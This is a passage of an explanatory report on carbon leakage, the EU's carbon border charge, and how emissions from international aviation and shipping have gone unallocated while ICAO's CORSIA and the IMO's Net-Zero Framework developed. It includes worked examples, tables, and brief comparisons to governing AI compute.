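The EU ETS allows a closer test because it puts a price on emissions that researchers can compare across industries. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing*, combined administrative data from the system with trade data from GTAP. Using four measures of how strict the policy was for each sector, they found no evidence of leakage in either net trade or trade between pairs of countries.

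The result doesn't seem to come from a lack of variation in carbon costs. In an earlier version with preliminary results, Naegele and Zaklan estimated that embedded carbon costs ranged from 0.1% to 50% of a product's price, and they still found no link between those costs and import growth.

In *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021) looked for leakage within multinational companies. A company with plants on several continents can shift production more easily than most firms, so leakage should appear in such companies first. Using the emissions these companies reported by region from 2007 to 2014, they found no evidence that the ETS had moved emissions out of Europe.

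These studies deserve more weight than the Kyoto ones on the effect of a carbon price, because they measure the cost that a sector or company faced. The Kyoto studies record only whether a country had a commitment, regardless of what the country was doing.

### Why forecasts and observations differ

Carbon prices were low for most of the period that the ETS studies cover. Companies had more allowances than they needed, and the price did not rise substantially until 2018. The studies therefore provide little evidence about leakage at today's price of about €75 a tonne.

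Heavy industry also got most of its allowances free. According to Garg (2026), in *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO*, the EU multiplies a sector's trade intensity (exports and imports relative to the size of the European market) by its emissions in kilograms per euro of value added, and counts the sector as at risk of moving emissions abroad if the result is above 0.2. A sector with a trade intensity of 30% and emissions of 1 kilogram per euro scores 0.3.

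Suppose a steelworks emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and needs a €75 allowance for each tonne emitted. Without free allowances, it would pay €150 per tonne of steel. If it gets 1.3 allowances free, it pays for only 0.7, or €52.50. It still saves €75 for each tonne of carbon dioxide it avoids, because it can buy one fewer allowance or sell a spare one, and it loses the free allowances if it closes. A simulation that assumes firms pay for every tonne leaves out this protection and will tend to predict more relocation.

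The studies and the models also cover different things. Lower fuel prices affect every country at once, so trade data can't reveal the leakage they cause, but a global model can include it. Many models also describe an economy that has fully adjusted, which can take decades because a steelworks lasts that long, though rented computation could move much sooner. A study could therefore find no leakage in goods trade over ten years even if there was some leakage overall.

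### Europe's charge at the border

Free allowances protect producers, but they also shield customers from the carbon cost of what they buy. The EU is replacing the allowances with the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), a charge on the emissions from making certain imports. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Imports have incurred the charge since January 2026, but no importer has paid it yet. *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable* (Silva, 2026) reports that certificate sales start on 1 February 2027 and that importers must surrender their certificates for 2026 by 30 September that year.

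One certificate covers one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. Its price follows the average auction price in the EU ETS. Argus Media's *CBAM certificate price at €75.28/t CO2e in 2Q26* (2026) gives a price of €75.36 for the first quarter of 2026 and €75.28 for the second. The importer deducts any carbon price already paid abroad and an adjustment for the free allowances that European producers still get. The table shows an invented shipment of 1,000 tonnes of steel, at €75 per certificate.

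| | While free allowances last | After they end in 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from making the steel (tonnes) | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Adjustment for free allowances | −1,300 | 0 |
| Carbon price paid abroad, in certificates | −100 | −100 |
| Certificates due | 600 | 1,900 |
| Cost | €45,000 | €142,500 |

The foreign producer supplies emissions data for its own plant, and an accredited verifier checks them. Without verified data, the importer has to use default values, which usually cost more. In *A guide to the EU CBAM*, a report for the think tank Sandbag, Neder (2026) calculates that defaults may still be cheaper for a flat-steel producer that exports less than 550 tonnes a year, presumably because verification has fixed costs. Plant data are far more precise than the industry averages in an MRIO model, but a producer that buys semi-finished steel also needs emissions data from its supplier.

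If the charge covers only basic materials, an importer can avoid it by buying a finished product instead of the steel. On 1 December 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to extend the charge to 417 downstream products from 2028. Makers of vehicles and farm machinery warned that reliable data for products with many components may not be ready, which would force importers to use default values that overstate emissions (Silva, 2026, *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*).

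Exporters can also send their cleanest goods to the EU and sell the rest elsewhere, as with resource shuffling in California. Neder estimates that Chinese exporters' goods would incur costs of €1,385 million in 2034 if they had China's average emissions, but only €303 million if the cleanest products went to the EU. The EU buys so little of China's output, such as 0.8% of its flat steel, that a few clean plants could supply most of what the EU buys.

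### How trading partners have responded

Russia challenged the charge at the WTO in May 2025, calling it "highly trade-restrictive and discriminatory", according to S&P Global's *Russia targets EU carbon policies in WTO showdown* (2025). The WTO set up a panel to hear the case in September 2026. Russia also argues that free allowances are an illegal export subsidy, because a sector's exports help it qualify for them. India is another prominent opponent, and Euronews' *Europe's climate tax risks opening a new trade war with India* (2026) describes growing opposition worldwide.

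Other responses are closer to what the EU hoped for. Importers can deduct a carbon price paid abroad, so a government that introduces one keeps money that would otherwise go to Europe. *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026) reports that the EU's detailed rules on deductions, from November 2026, explicitly include Turkey's emissions trading system. Indian industry groups have called for stronger carbon markets at home, and Britain is preparing its own border charge for 2027.

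### The inventories stay the same

The EU has added a consumption-side carbon charge, which it collects from importing companies, but it still counts national emissions by territory. When a Dutch company imports Chinese steel and surrenders certificates for the emissions from making it, those emissions still count toward China's total, not the Netherlands'.

The result is only partly consumption-based. A European steelworks needs allowances for the emissions from steel it exports, although consumption-based accounting would assign those emissions to the foreign buyer. Importers pay nothing on goods outside the covered list. For covered goods, though, moving production abroad to serve European customers no longer avoids the carbon price, and the EU achieved this without asking any other government to accept new accounts.

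## Why are the emissions of international ships and aircraft assigned to no country?

A steelworks stays in one place, so its emissions clearly come from one country's territory. But a container ship in the middle of the Pacific is in nobody's territory, and an aircraft can cross ten countries in a night without landing in any of them. Climate negotiators were discussing how to assign these emissions before the first UN climate conference in 1995, and the question is still on the agenda.

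Energy statisticians call the fuel for international ships and aircraft "bunker fuel". The Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's *Allocation and control of emissions from bunker fuels* (1994), a note for the body that drew up the climate convention, explains that, in theory, a country should treat fuel that its own ships buy abroad as an import and fuel that it sells to foreign ships as something like an export. In practice, most countries put all the fuel they supply for international transport in a separate category and don't count what their carriers buy elsewhere. The IPCC chose to list the emissions separately "for the time being", expecting governments to agree later on how to allocate them.

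These emissions were a small share of the world total, but assigning them to countries would have greatly increased some national totals. UNFCCC's 1996 options paper estimated that international civil aviation burned 138 million tonnes of fuel a year. That releases 435 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 2% of world emissions in 1990. According to the 1994 note, counting bunker fuel in the country where it was sold would add over 50% to the fuel emissions of some smaller countries with major harbours and airports.

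### Eight rules for one flight

The 1996 paper sets out eight options. To compare them, suppose a Dutch airline flies an Irish-registered plane from São Paulo to Amsterdam. The airline buys all the fuel for the flight in Brazil, and the plane burns 80 tonnes of it, emitting about 252 tonnes of carbon dioxide. One passenger is a German who will change planes in Amsterdam and fly on to Copenhagen.

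| Rule | Who answers for the emissions | SBSTA's choice in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No allocation | No country | Kept |
| 2. In proportion to national emissions | Every country, for a small part | Dropped |
| 3. Place of fuel sale | Brazil | Kept |
| 4. Nationality of operator or registration | The Netherlands or Ireland | Kept |
| 5. Route of the aircraft | Brazil, the Netherlands, or 126 tonnes each | Kept |
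| 6. Route of the passenger or cargo | For the German's share: Brazil, Denmark, or half each | Kept |
| 7. Origin of the passenger or owner of the cargo | For the German's share: Germany | Dropped |
| 8. National airspace | Countries under the flight path, and nobody for the Atlantic | Dropped |

The secretariat had marked the last four as less practical because they needed too much data or left too many emissions out. SBSTA kept two of them anyway and dropped the proportional rule, which needed hardly any data. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Greenhouse gas emissions from international aviation and allocation options* lists the questions SBSTA considered relevant, including whether a country could control the emissions assigned to it, whether the polluter would pay, and whether the rule covered all international emissions.

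### No country, or every country

Under the first option, countries report bunker emissions separately and leave them out of their national totals. Policymakers then need only a world figure. Each country still has to separate domestic from international fuel, though, and many found this hard. Only seven industrialised countries reported separate aviation figures for 1990. A government could also lower its national total by classifying some domestic fuel as international. SBSTA kept the option because it was the existing practice and left room for a worldwide measure, but it wanted governments to recognise that this made the international community responsible for the emissions. The secretariat had pointed out that ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, is not a party to the climate convention, so final responsibility would have to lie elsewhere.

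The proportional rule would raise every country's total by the same percentage, about 2% for aviation in 1990. It needs only national totals and a world figure for bunkers, and an airline can't avoid it by changing its route or its flag. But it gives a country almost no reason to fly less. A country with 1% of the world's total national emissions would be assigned 4.35 million of the 435 million tonnes. If its government eliminated flights that emitted 3 million tonnes, its allocation would fall by only 30,000 tonnes. The Danish agency objects that a country's allocation is unrelated to how much aviation it has, which violates the polluter-pays principle.

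### Where the fuel is sold

Counting fuel where it is sold is the easiest rule to apply. Governments already collect sales figures, and they would not need to separate domestic from international sales if bunker fuel went into the national total. There is also a precedent, since road fuel is already counted where it is sold. SBSTA kept this rule as an option.

A rule that assigns emissions to the country where fuel is sold is also easy to avoid. An airline can fill up where fuel is cheap and carry the surplus to its next stop, a practice called tankering. If a plane leaves Brazil with 10 tonnes of fuel that it burns on a later flight out of Amsterdam, about 32 tonnes of carbon dioxide count against Brazil instead of the Netherlands. The extra weight limits tankering on long flights. Ships have much larger tanks, and according to the 1994 note, price differences strongly influence where they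 buy fuel. If only industrialised countries had limits, ships could refuel elsewhere and emit just as much.

The rule suits aircraft better than ships. Most planes take on roughly the fuel they need for their next flight, so the country of sale is usually the country of departure. A ship may stop at a port only to refuel, then sail a long way on that fuel.

### The operator or the flag

The fourth option would assign emissions by the nationality of the transport company, the country where the ship or aircraft is registered, or the country of the operator. Its main advantage is that a government can regulate its own companies everywhere they operate, for example by setting fuel standards or charging a levy. Airlines also keep records of the fuel they buy. According to the 1994 note, however, governments would need entirely new reporting procedures, and only some countries might impose them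 on their carriers.

If emissions were assigned to the operator's country, a country with a large carrier would be responsible for emissions from journeys that never touched its territory. This rule could roughly double the national total for Denmark, which has large shipping companies.

The note also warned that "registrations are easily changed", especially for ships. Owners choose a flag largely for financial reasons, and they might move their ships to another register if a government tried to discuss controls. A company's nationality was little better as a basis for assigning emissions, because the firm that formally carries out a voyage may be the local affiliate of a foreign group. The UN's trade and development body had already reported that nationality was becoming less meaningful for multinational companies. Even national airlines were being privatised and operating more internationally.

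The 1996 paper explains that a ship may fly one country's flag while its owner, the owner's parent companies, its manager, its crewing agency and its charterers are spread across several others. SBSTA kept the option despite these complications. An AI compute cap based on the operator's state would face some of the same problems, because a cloud company can set up a foreign affiliate far more easily than it can move a data centre.

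### The route, the passenger and the cargo

Allocation by route assigns a journey's emissions to the country of departure, the country of arrival or both. This prevents tankering from shifting emissions between accounts, because the allocation doesn't depend on where the fuel came from. It requires countries to share information and estimate the fuel burned on each leg. No agreed method existed in 1996, but the Danish agency thought that flight records from air traffic authorities, combined with a model of fuel use by aircraft type, could supply the estimates. Such records can also help estimate the warming effect of nitrogen oxides, which depends on the engine and the plane's altitude.

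A carrier could weaken this rule by adding a stop. If the rule counted arrivals, a ship from Brazil to Rotterdam could stop first at a port in a country with no limit, and only the last leg would count against the Netherlands. The rule would also burden countries with hub airports, where many passengers only change planes.

The sixth option follows the passenger or the cargo instead of the vehicle. This should keep the German passenger's emissions out of the Netherlands' account, but the Danish agency found that the rule would burden hubs too, presumably because the available statistics cover individual flights and not whole trips. The final destination can also be hard to establish. According to the 1994 note, sea freight for a landlocked country always has an intermediate destination in another country. The rule also requires dividing the fuel between passengers and freight. If the plane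 from São Paulo carries 30 tonnes of passengers and luggage and 15 tonnes of cargo, a division by weight assigns 84 of the 252 tonnes to the cargo. Counting the seats and galleys as passenger weight would reduce the cargo's share. Splitting shipments or changing the stated destination could probably shift some emissions between accounts. SBSTA kept the option even though it requires a lot of data.

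The seventh option would assign emissions to the passenger's country, or to the country of the cargo's owner. The Danish agency thought this option probably fitted the polluter-pays principle best, and it would remove the burden on hubs. It is the closest of the eight to consumption-based accounting. But airlines mostly kept their data on passengers' origins private, and travel surveys did not exist everywhere. A trading company in another country could also take ownership of cargo during the voyage. SBSTA dropped the option because of the data it required.

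The last option, assigning emissions by national airspace, is ordinary territorial accounting applied to aircraft. The equivalent for ships would be national waters. Compilers would have to match fuel use to flight paths, which is difficult but possible in principle. A carrier could also reduce the emissions counted by changing its route. SBSTA dropped the option because much international flying takes place over the sea, where emissions would be assigned to no country.

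### Which countries would have answered for more?

In 2000 the Dutch consultancy CE Delft calculated how different rules would divide aviation emissions among countries. The Danish agency used the results to compare the rules. For most countries, it made little difference whether emissions were assigned by fuel sales, the aircraft's route or the route of passengers and cargo. Each of these rules assigned more than a third of the emissions to countries outside the group of industrialised countries with targets under the climate treaties.

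| Rule | Main effect in the comparison |
|---|---|
| In proportion to national emissions | Small additions for Austria, France, Sweden and Switzerland, which have a lot of hydro or nuclear power |
| Fuel sale, aircraft route, passenger or cargo route | Similar totals for most countries, with more than a third outside the industrialised group |
| Nationality of the airline | More for industrialised countries, whose airlines buy fuel in developing ones |
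| Origin of the passenger or owner of the cargo | The highest share for industrialised countries |

The last result is weaker than the others because nobody had figures for the nationality of passengers and cargo, so the calculation divided the emissions according to GDP. Two countries with the same GDP would have been assigned the same emissions even if one country's residents flew far more than the other's.

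The Danish agency thought the operator rule could be fairer to developing countries, because many of the people flying to and from them probably live in richer countries. But the destination and the airline's home country also benefit from flights that bring tourists. The agency concluded that a fair allocation is hard to define.

### Kyoto passes the question on

The first conference of the climate convention's members, in 1995, invited ICAO and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, to help SBSTA with the "allocation and control" of bunker emissions. Two years later the Kyoto Protocol separated the two tasks. Under Article 2.2, industrialised countries were to pursue limits or reductions through the two agencies, while the allocation question stayed with SBSTA. UNFCCC's *Emissions from fuels used for international aviation and maritime transport* explains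 that Kyoto's binding national limits did not apply to these emissions because national totals excluded them. The Paris Agreement's reporting rules also exclude them from national totals. Domestic flights do count toward those totals, and ATC News' *COP 31* (2026) describes the same division between ICAO and the climate treaties.

In 1999 the European Union proposed that SBSTA choose an allocation rule by 2005, in time for Kyoto's second round of targets. It was also willing to consider leaving the emissions unallocated if ICAO and the IMO made demonstrable progress.

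The Danish agency reports that Denmark asked EU members in December 2002 how they preferred to assign these emissions. By the agency's deadline, six member states and the European Commission had replied, but only Austria, Spain and the Commission had ranked any options. For aviation, the Commission preferred fuel sales and Spain preferred the airline's nationality. Austria wanted to assign emissions to companies, with a cap for each, rather than to countries. For ships, the Commission's first choice was the route. These views were preliminary and came from only a few governments, but all of them belonged to the EU, which officially wanted an answer within three years.

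In November 2006, the chair of SBSTA consulted members about how to consider emissions from international transport fuel and reported that they could not agree even on that, according to UNFCCC's record of the session. The discussions have since become more routine, though still contentious at times. ATAG's *COP/29 Aviation Report*, by an aviation industry association, introduces its account of the November 2024 talks with the remark "I could write this section on autopilot". UNFCCC's *Emissions from fuel used for international aviation and maritime transport* (2024), a draft from June of that year, uses square brackets to mark text that negotiators have not agreed, and even the sentence recording that SBSTA had continued to consider the subject is in brackets.

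A year later, SBSTA's chair tried to close the item without discussion, according to ATAG's *COP/30 Aviation Report* (2025). China objected, and members met for 50 minutes, mostly to discuss the shipping agency's troubled negotiations, then agreed to continue at the next session. At that session, in June 2026, SBSTA concluded only that it had continued considering the matter and would do so again in November, according to UNFCCC's *Report of the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice* (2026).

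The November session closed late on the 14th. Kung (2026), in *Cop 31 presidencies outline mode of work for final stretch of talks*, names the main items that negotiators had failed to resolve, and bunker fuels are not among them. An agreement on allocation after 31 years would have been major news, so SBSTA most likely postponed the subject again with a short procedural conclusion.

### Why governments never agreed

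Poor data were a good reason to wait in 1996, but they cannot explain why the emissions were still unassigned decades later. In 1999 the EU accepted an estimate that countries might need three to five years to set up reporting by operator, by route or by passenger and cargo. Even if that estimate was optimistic, governments had enough time. They could also have assigned emissions by fuel sales, for which they already had most of the data.

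Both early papers stress that a government acting alone would have little control over these emissions. If one country taxed fuel or set strict standards, carriers could refuel, register or stop elsewhere. This is a strong reason to regulate ships and aircraft jointly, but it does little to justify leaving their emissions out of national accounts. Luxembourg also has little control over foreign drivers, yet the fuel they buy there counts in its emissions total.

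The distribution of the burden explains more. Countries with major ports would lose under one rule, the home countries of airlines under another, and countries with hub airports under a third. The climate convention's members normally decide by consensus, so a few determined countries can block a choice that hurts them. Three of the aviation rules give similar results, which suggests that most countries had little reason to fear the choice among them. But each of the three would still have raised the total of nearly every country with international flights, while leaving the emissions unallocated raised no country's total. Countries with binding limits would have wanted looser targets in return. The EU recognised this in 1999, when it said that future commitments would have to take account of the large changes for some countries.

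Countries also disagree over principle. The climate convention expects richer countries to do more, under the formula of "common but differentiated responsibilities", while ICAO and the IMO generally try to apply the same rules to every carrier. A draft from the November 2024 session, UNFCCC (2024), has a bracketed sentence affirming the convention's formula for bunker emissions. This disagreement helps explain why members struggle to agree even on a text that welcomes the agencies' work. It explains less well why members originally failed to choose a rule, since Europe's governments could not agree among themselves in 2002.

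Some campaigners blame oil exporters. Climate Action Network's *ECO 6, COP30* (2025) accuses Saudi Arabia of using talk of consensus to protect its oil sales. In October 2025, Saudi Arabia did move to postpone the IMO's decision on a climate framework, but that dispute was about regulating ships, not about which country should count their emissions. Its motives in the allocation talks may be similar, but the newsletter offers little evidence of this.

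The most persuasive explanation is that a temporary arrangement suited most governments well enough to become permanent. The 1994 note had warned that accounting for these emissions separately might give governments limited incentives to reduce them. After Kyoto, governments could also point to work at the two agencies. ICAO (2025) reported to SBSTA on CORSIA, its offsetting scheme for airlines. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the shipping talks produced a weakened climate text in December 2026. Neither the airline scheme nor the shipping talks require SBSTA to choose among the eight options.

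Leaving these emissions out of every national account causes a problem when airlines buy reductions from other sectors. Suppose an airline pays a German power company to emit 100 tonnes less, and claims the reduction against its own flights. Germany's inventory also falls by 100 tonnes, so the airline and Germany can both claim the same cut. No national account includes the flights, so the double counting can't be corrected there. The Danish agency cites Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which warned in 2002 that countries would have to include aviation in their inventories if airlines joined a market for such reductions.

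## What replaced national allocation for aviation and shipping?

While SBSTA left the allocation question open, ICAO and the IMO worked on rules that don't require an answer to it. Each airline or ship has the same duty whatever its nationality, and its emissions aren't added to any country's total. Governments still have to enforce the rules, but a government doesn't move closer to breaking a national limit when its carriers burn more fuel. A compute agreement could similarly limit large clusters or cloud companies directly.

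### Equal treatment and unequal duties

In *Left on the High Seas*, Faber and Rensma (2008) blame the lack of progress mainly on two principles that seem to conflict. The climate treaties require more of rich countries, while the two agencies generally treat all carriers alike. In both agencies, many developing countries argued that limits on their own ships and aircraft would contradict the treaties.

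Owners can easily change a ship's flag, which would undermine a compromise that limited only ships flying a rich country's flag. The flag is also a poor guide to whether the owner comes from a rich country. In the 2007 data that Faber and Rensma use, only one of the ten largest ship registers (Greece's) belonged to a country with duties under Kyoto, yet people and companies from such countries controlled over two thirds of the fleet. Panama had by far the largest register but was not among the ten largest owner countries.

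Faber and Rensma saw two better ways to combine the principles. Governments could ask more of ships on routes to and from rich countries, whoever owned them, or they could charge all ships alike and spend more of the money in poorer countries. The second method would cover more emissions and be harder to evade, but it would raise the price of poor countries' imports. ICAO's scheme for airlines differentiates by route, while the IMO's plan for ships would differentiate by how the money is spent.

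### How CORSIA works

ICAO's members agreed in 2016 to set up CORSIA, under which airlines pay for emission cuts elsewhere to offset growth in international flight emissions. A route is covered only if the countries at both ends take part. All airlines on a covered route have the same duty, so a Kenyan and a French airline flying between Nairobi and Paris would be treated alike. Each airline reports its emissions to one state, which checks the figures, but the emissions don't count against that state.

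Participation was voluntary in the pilot phase (2021 to 2023) and the first phase (2024 to 2026). From 2027 to 2035 it is mandatory for countries with a significant share of world air traffic, including China and India, which had not volunteered. The least developed countries, small island states and landlocked developing countries are exempt unless they choose to join.

Since 2024 the baseline has been 85% of 2019 emissions on the covered routes. An airline's duty depends on how far the whole sector exceeds it:

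growth factor = (sector's emissions this year − 85% of its 2019 emissions) ÷ sector's emissions this year

airline's duty = airline's emissions this year × growth factor

Suppose airlines emitted 400 million tonnes on covered routes in 2019 and 425 million this year. The baseline is 340 million, so this year's emissions exceed it by 85 million. The growth factor is that excess divided by this year's emissions, or 20%. An airline that emits 5 million tonnes this year therefore has to offset 1 million. It does this by buying credits from projects outside aviation, and the country hosting a project must agree not to count the same cut towards its own target. Airlines can also reduce the amount they have to offset by using approved cleaner fuels.

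The airline owes 1 million tonnes whether it emitted 2 million or 5 million in 2019. From 2033, 15% of the calculation will depend on the airline's own growth. On the same figures, it would then owe about 1.35 million tonnes if it emitted 2 million in 2019, and about 0.96 million if it emitted 5 million.

CORSIA therefore gives an airline little reason to burn less fuel. With a growth factor of 20%, avoiding one tonne of emissions saves the airline about a fifth of a credit. Gabbatiss (2025) writes in *Q&A*, a Carbon Brief explainer, that a $380 charge planned for ships was about 20 times the CORSIA credit price in April 2025 and about 100 times the 2022 average. This implies an April 2025 price of roughly $19, at which the airline in the example saves less than $4 for each tonne it avoids.

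More than 130 countries now take part in CORSIA, according to Orient Aviation's *IATA marks the 10th anniversary of CORSIA* (2026), which relays figures from IATA, the airlines' trade association. IATA expects the scheme to have "mitigated" about 200 million tonnes by the end of 2026. Nearly all of that must come from 2024 to 2026, since the pandemic kept emissions below the baseline in the pilot years. But airlines have until January 2028 to hand in credits for the first phase, so the figure is closer to the amount they must offset than the amount they have already offset. At $19 a credit, the credits would cost about $3.8 billion.

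IATA expects that from 2027 CORSIA will cover about 85% of emissions, presumably meaning those of international aviation. Airlines will still offset only the emissions above the baseline. IATA's *Climate Policy Must Enable the Transition, Not Complicate It* describes the market for offset credits as in its infancy.

### A fuel standard with a price

In 2023 the IMO's members set a goal of net-zero emissions from shipping by or around 2050, but disagreed about how to reach it. According to Gabbatiss, more than 60 countries wanted a levy on every tonne emitted. Pacific islands asked for at least $150 a tonne, and the main shipowners' association suggested $20. China, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and others preferred a fuel standard with tradable credits, under which ships would pay only for emissions above a threshold. In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved a compromise, the Net-Zero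 Framework, which is a fuel standard with two thresholds.

The framework would apply to ships over 5,000 gross tonnage, which IMO (2025) says produce 85% of international shipping's carbon dioxide. It would limit fuel intensity, the greenhouse gases released per unit of energy, including those from producing the fuel. The reference level is 93.3 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule. The easier "base" target is 4% below that level in 2028 and 30% below it in 2035, while the stricter "direct compliance" target is 17% below it in 2028 and 43% below it in 2035 (Bunker Index, 2025).

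A ship that misses a target has to buy "remedial units", which cost $380 for each tonne of emissions above the base target and $100 for each tonne between the two targets. The table applies these prices to a ship that burns about 10,000 tonnes of conventional fuel a year, containing 400 million megajoules of energy and producing 37,320 tonnes of emissions.

| | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Base target (grams per megajoule) | 89.57 | 85.84 |
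| Direct compliance target (grams per megajoule) | 77.44 | 73.71 |
| Tonnes above the base target, at $380 | 1,492 | 2,984 |
| Tonnes between the targets, at $100 | 4,852 | 4,852 |
| Payment | $1.05 million | $1.62 million |
| Average per tonne emitted | $28 | $43 |

A ship that does better than the stricter target earns surplus units, which it can save for up to two years or sell. The buyer can use them only for its emissions above the base target, as DNV's *GHG Fuel Intensity (GFI)* explains, so the $100 payments all go to the IMO's fund. The framework does not limit total emissions, so a ship that sails twice as far on the same fuel can comply by paying twice as much.

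The framework treats countries differently through its fund, which would help developing countries, especially small islands and the least developed, pay for the transition. The fund would also reward ships that use very clean fuels. Researchers at University College London (UCL), cited by Gabbatiss, expected it to raise $11–12 billion a year at first. They also estimated that the fuel rewards alone might need $12–24 billion a year in the early 2030s, which would leave nothing for poorer countries.

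The UCL researchers expected the framework to cut shipping's emissions to only 10% below their 2008 level by 2030, short of the IMO's goal of at least 20%. *From compromise to consequence*, an assessment of the framework, attributes the shortfall to targets that tighten too slowly and a price that applies to only some of a ship's emissions.

### Two postponements

Saudi Arabia forced a vote in April 2025 and lost by 63 to 16. The EU, China, India and Brazil voted in favour, while Russia and the United Arab Emirates joined Saudi Arabia against. Pacific islands were among the abstainers because they wanted something stronger. The United States had already left the talks.

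The committee met in October 2025 to consider formally adopting the framework. Before the meeting, the United States threatened tariffs and port charges in response to the measure, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025). Saudi Arabia proposed a one-year delay and this time won the vote, 57 to 49. CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt net zero framework* records 21 abstentions. China and India voted for the delay, and Greece and Cyprus abstained, although both had supported the framework in April.

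States with large ship registers have unusual power in these talks because states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn a decision by objecting in writing. Liberia, which has one of the largest registers, opposed adoption. Ships could change flags too easily for registration to be a good basis for allocating emissions, but registration still affects whether a worldwide rule can pass. The United States seems to have understood this. During the next round of talks, Laura DiBella, the head of its Federal Maritime Commission, said she had warned major flag states of consequences worth "billions of dollars" if they backed the framework, according to MarineLink's *US Threatens Shipping Sanctions Over Global Carbon Tax Proposal* (2026).

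That round ended in London on 4 December 2026, again without adoption. The committee spent the day reserved for a possible vote on further negotiation. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, explained that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make the rules harder to implement (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). The supporters may also have lacked the votes. Adoption requires a two-thirds majority, and observers quoted in Eco-Business' *Global green shipping deal still on course, say advocates* had estimated that spring that slightly more than half of voting countries were in favour.

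Members instead agreed to use a three-page outline as the basis for a new legal text. Carbon Brief reports that the outline replaces the two sets of targets with a single set that would later split in two, and gives no numbers for either. Companies could also comply by investing in projects that make shipping cleaner, an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Since the investments could earn returns, a company might profit from missing its target. The rules would take effect in 2029, with the first compliance period starting on 1 January 2030, two years later than under the original framework. Talks resume in April 2027, and Dominguez told members that the outline "is not agreed text".

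The EU, Brazil, small island states and, once again, China backed the original framework in December. They argue that shipowners need to know the rules before they invest in new ships and fuels, and that poorer countries need the fund. The US opposes the framework. In Ship & Bunker's *US Says IMO Net-Zero Framework "Cannot Be Adopted, Will Never Be Enforced"* (2026), DiBella calls for a single target and voluntary compliance, with no carbon tax or IMO fund. Some delegations also argue that the pollution treaty the IMO wants to amend does not allow mandatory payments, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026).

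DiBella's commission estimates that the framework would cost shipping $53–265 billion a year. This looks far too high for the early years. Large ships burned 211 million tonnes of fuel in 2023. If they all kept using conventional fuel and paid the 2028 rate in the table, the bill would be about $22 billion. Ships would switch to cleaner fuel only where that cost less than paying, so switching would lower the total. The commission's range could be more plausible for the late 2030s, when the targets would be much stricter, but nobody has set prices for those years.

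### Did the sectoral route work better than allocation would have?

The early record is poor. Faber and Rensma report that from 1990 to 2005 emissions from international aviation rose by 36% and those from shipping almost doubled, while global carbon dioxide emissions rose by 28%. By 2008 neither agency had gone much beyond voluntary efficiency guidelines and better air traffic management. By 2019 aviation emissions were more than double their 1990 level.

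Shipping has done better since then. IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC 83), 7 to 11 April 2025* (2025) reports that carbon intensity, roughly the emissions per unit of transport, fell 31% between 2008 and 2023. Gao puts the fall at 33.1% by 2025. The IMO deserves only part of the credit, because most of the improvement came before 2019 and its efficiency rules for existing ships took effect in 2022, though it had set design standards for new ships earlier. Total fuel use fell only from 213 million tonnes in 2019 to 211 million in 2023 because growth in shipping offset most of the efficiency gain.

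National allocation might not have done much better in the same years. Kyoto's limits applied only from 2008, and most allocation rules would have assigned much of the emissions to countries without a limit. Faber and Rensma add that countries were reluctant to accept responsibility for these emissions without an international policy to reduce them.

The agencies compare less favourably with national allocation after 2015, when nearly every country adopted its own climate target. If national totals had included emissions from ships and aircraft, a government could have tightened its target to cover them without needing two thirds of the IMO to agree. Carriers could still have avoided some of its measures. But under the sectoral route, opponents of a worldwide rule have been able to delay it for everyone.

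The IMO has at least built a record of the emissions it wants to regulate. Large ships must report their fuel use each year, whichever flag they fly. In April 2025 its environment committee approved a draft change that would let the treaty's members see the figures for each named ship. Governments know much less about the world's AI clusters.

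## What happened when the EU charged foreign airlines for their emissions?

In 2008, without waiting for ICAO to price emissions from international flights, the EU adopted Directive 2008/101/EC, which brought aviation into the EU ETS from January 2012. Every airline, whatever its nationality, had to surrender allowances for the whole of any flight into or out of an EU airport, including the part over the high seas and other countries.

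Like CORSIA later, the directive made airlines responsible for their emissions and did not add those emissions to any country's inventory. Foreign governments still saw it as an attempt to regulate their airlines outside Europe, and within a year they had forced the EU to give up most of it.

### A flight from San Francisco

US airlines gave the EU's court the example of a flight from San Francisco to London, which produces only 9% of its emissions in EU airspace. The table applies the airlines' percentages to a plane that burns 70 tonnes of fuel and emits about 220 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

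| Where the plane is | Share of emissions | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| US airspace | 29% | 64 |
| Canadian airspace | 37% | 81 |
| High seas | 25% | 55 |
| EU airspace | 9% | 20 |
| Whole flight | 100% | 220 |

Under the directive, the airline needed 220 allowances for this flight. A rule that counted only EU airspace would have required 20.

The cost was small at first because the EU gave away most aviation allowances. An airline whose free allowances covered 80% of its emissions would have bought 44 for this flight. At the early 2012 price of around €7, they would have cost about €310, or roughly €1 for each of 300 passengers. Brazzola (2026), in *EU Aviation between Crisis and Climate Policy*, notes that free allocation to airlines ended in 2026 and gives an allowance price of €66–93. Under the same rule now, the airline would pay between €14,500 and €20,500, or about €48–68 per passenger.

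An airline that surrendered too few allowances owed a fine of €100 for each missing one, and the EU could ban a persistent offender from its airports. The directive also allowed the EU to exempt flights arriving from a country that took its own climate measures, so a government that disliked the charge could in principle replace part of it with its own.

### The airlines' case

The Air Transport Association of America and three of its members (American, Continental and United) challenged the British measures that implemented the directive. Clifford Chance's *EU Aviation Emissions* (2011) explains that the English High Court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice, the only court that can declare an EU directive invalid.

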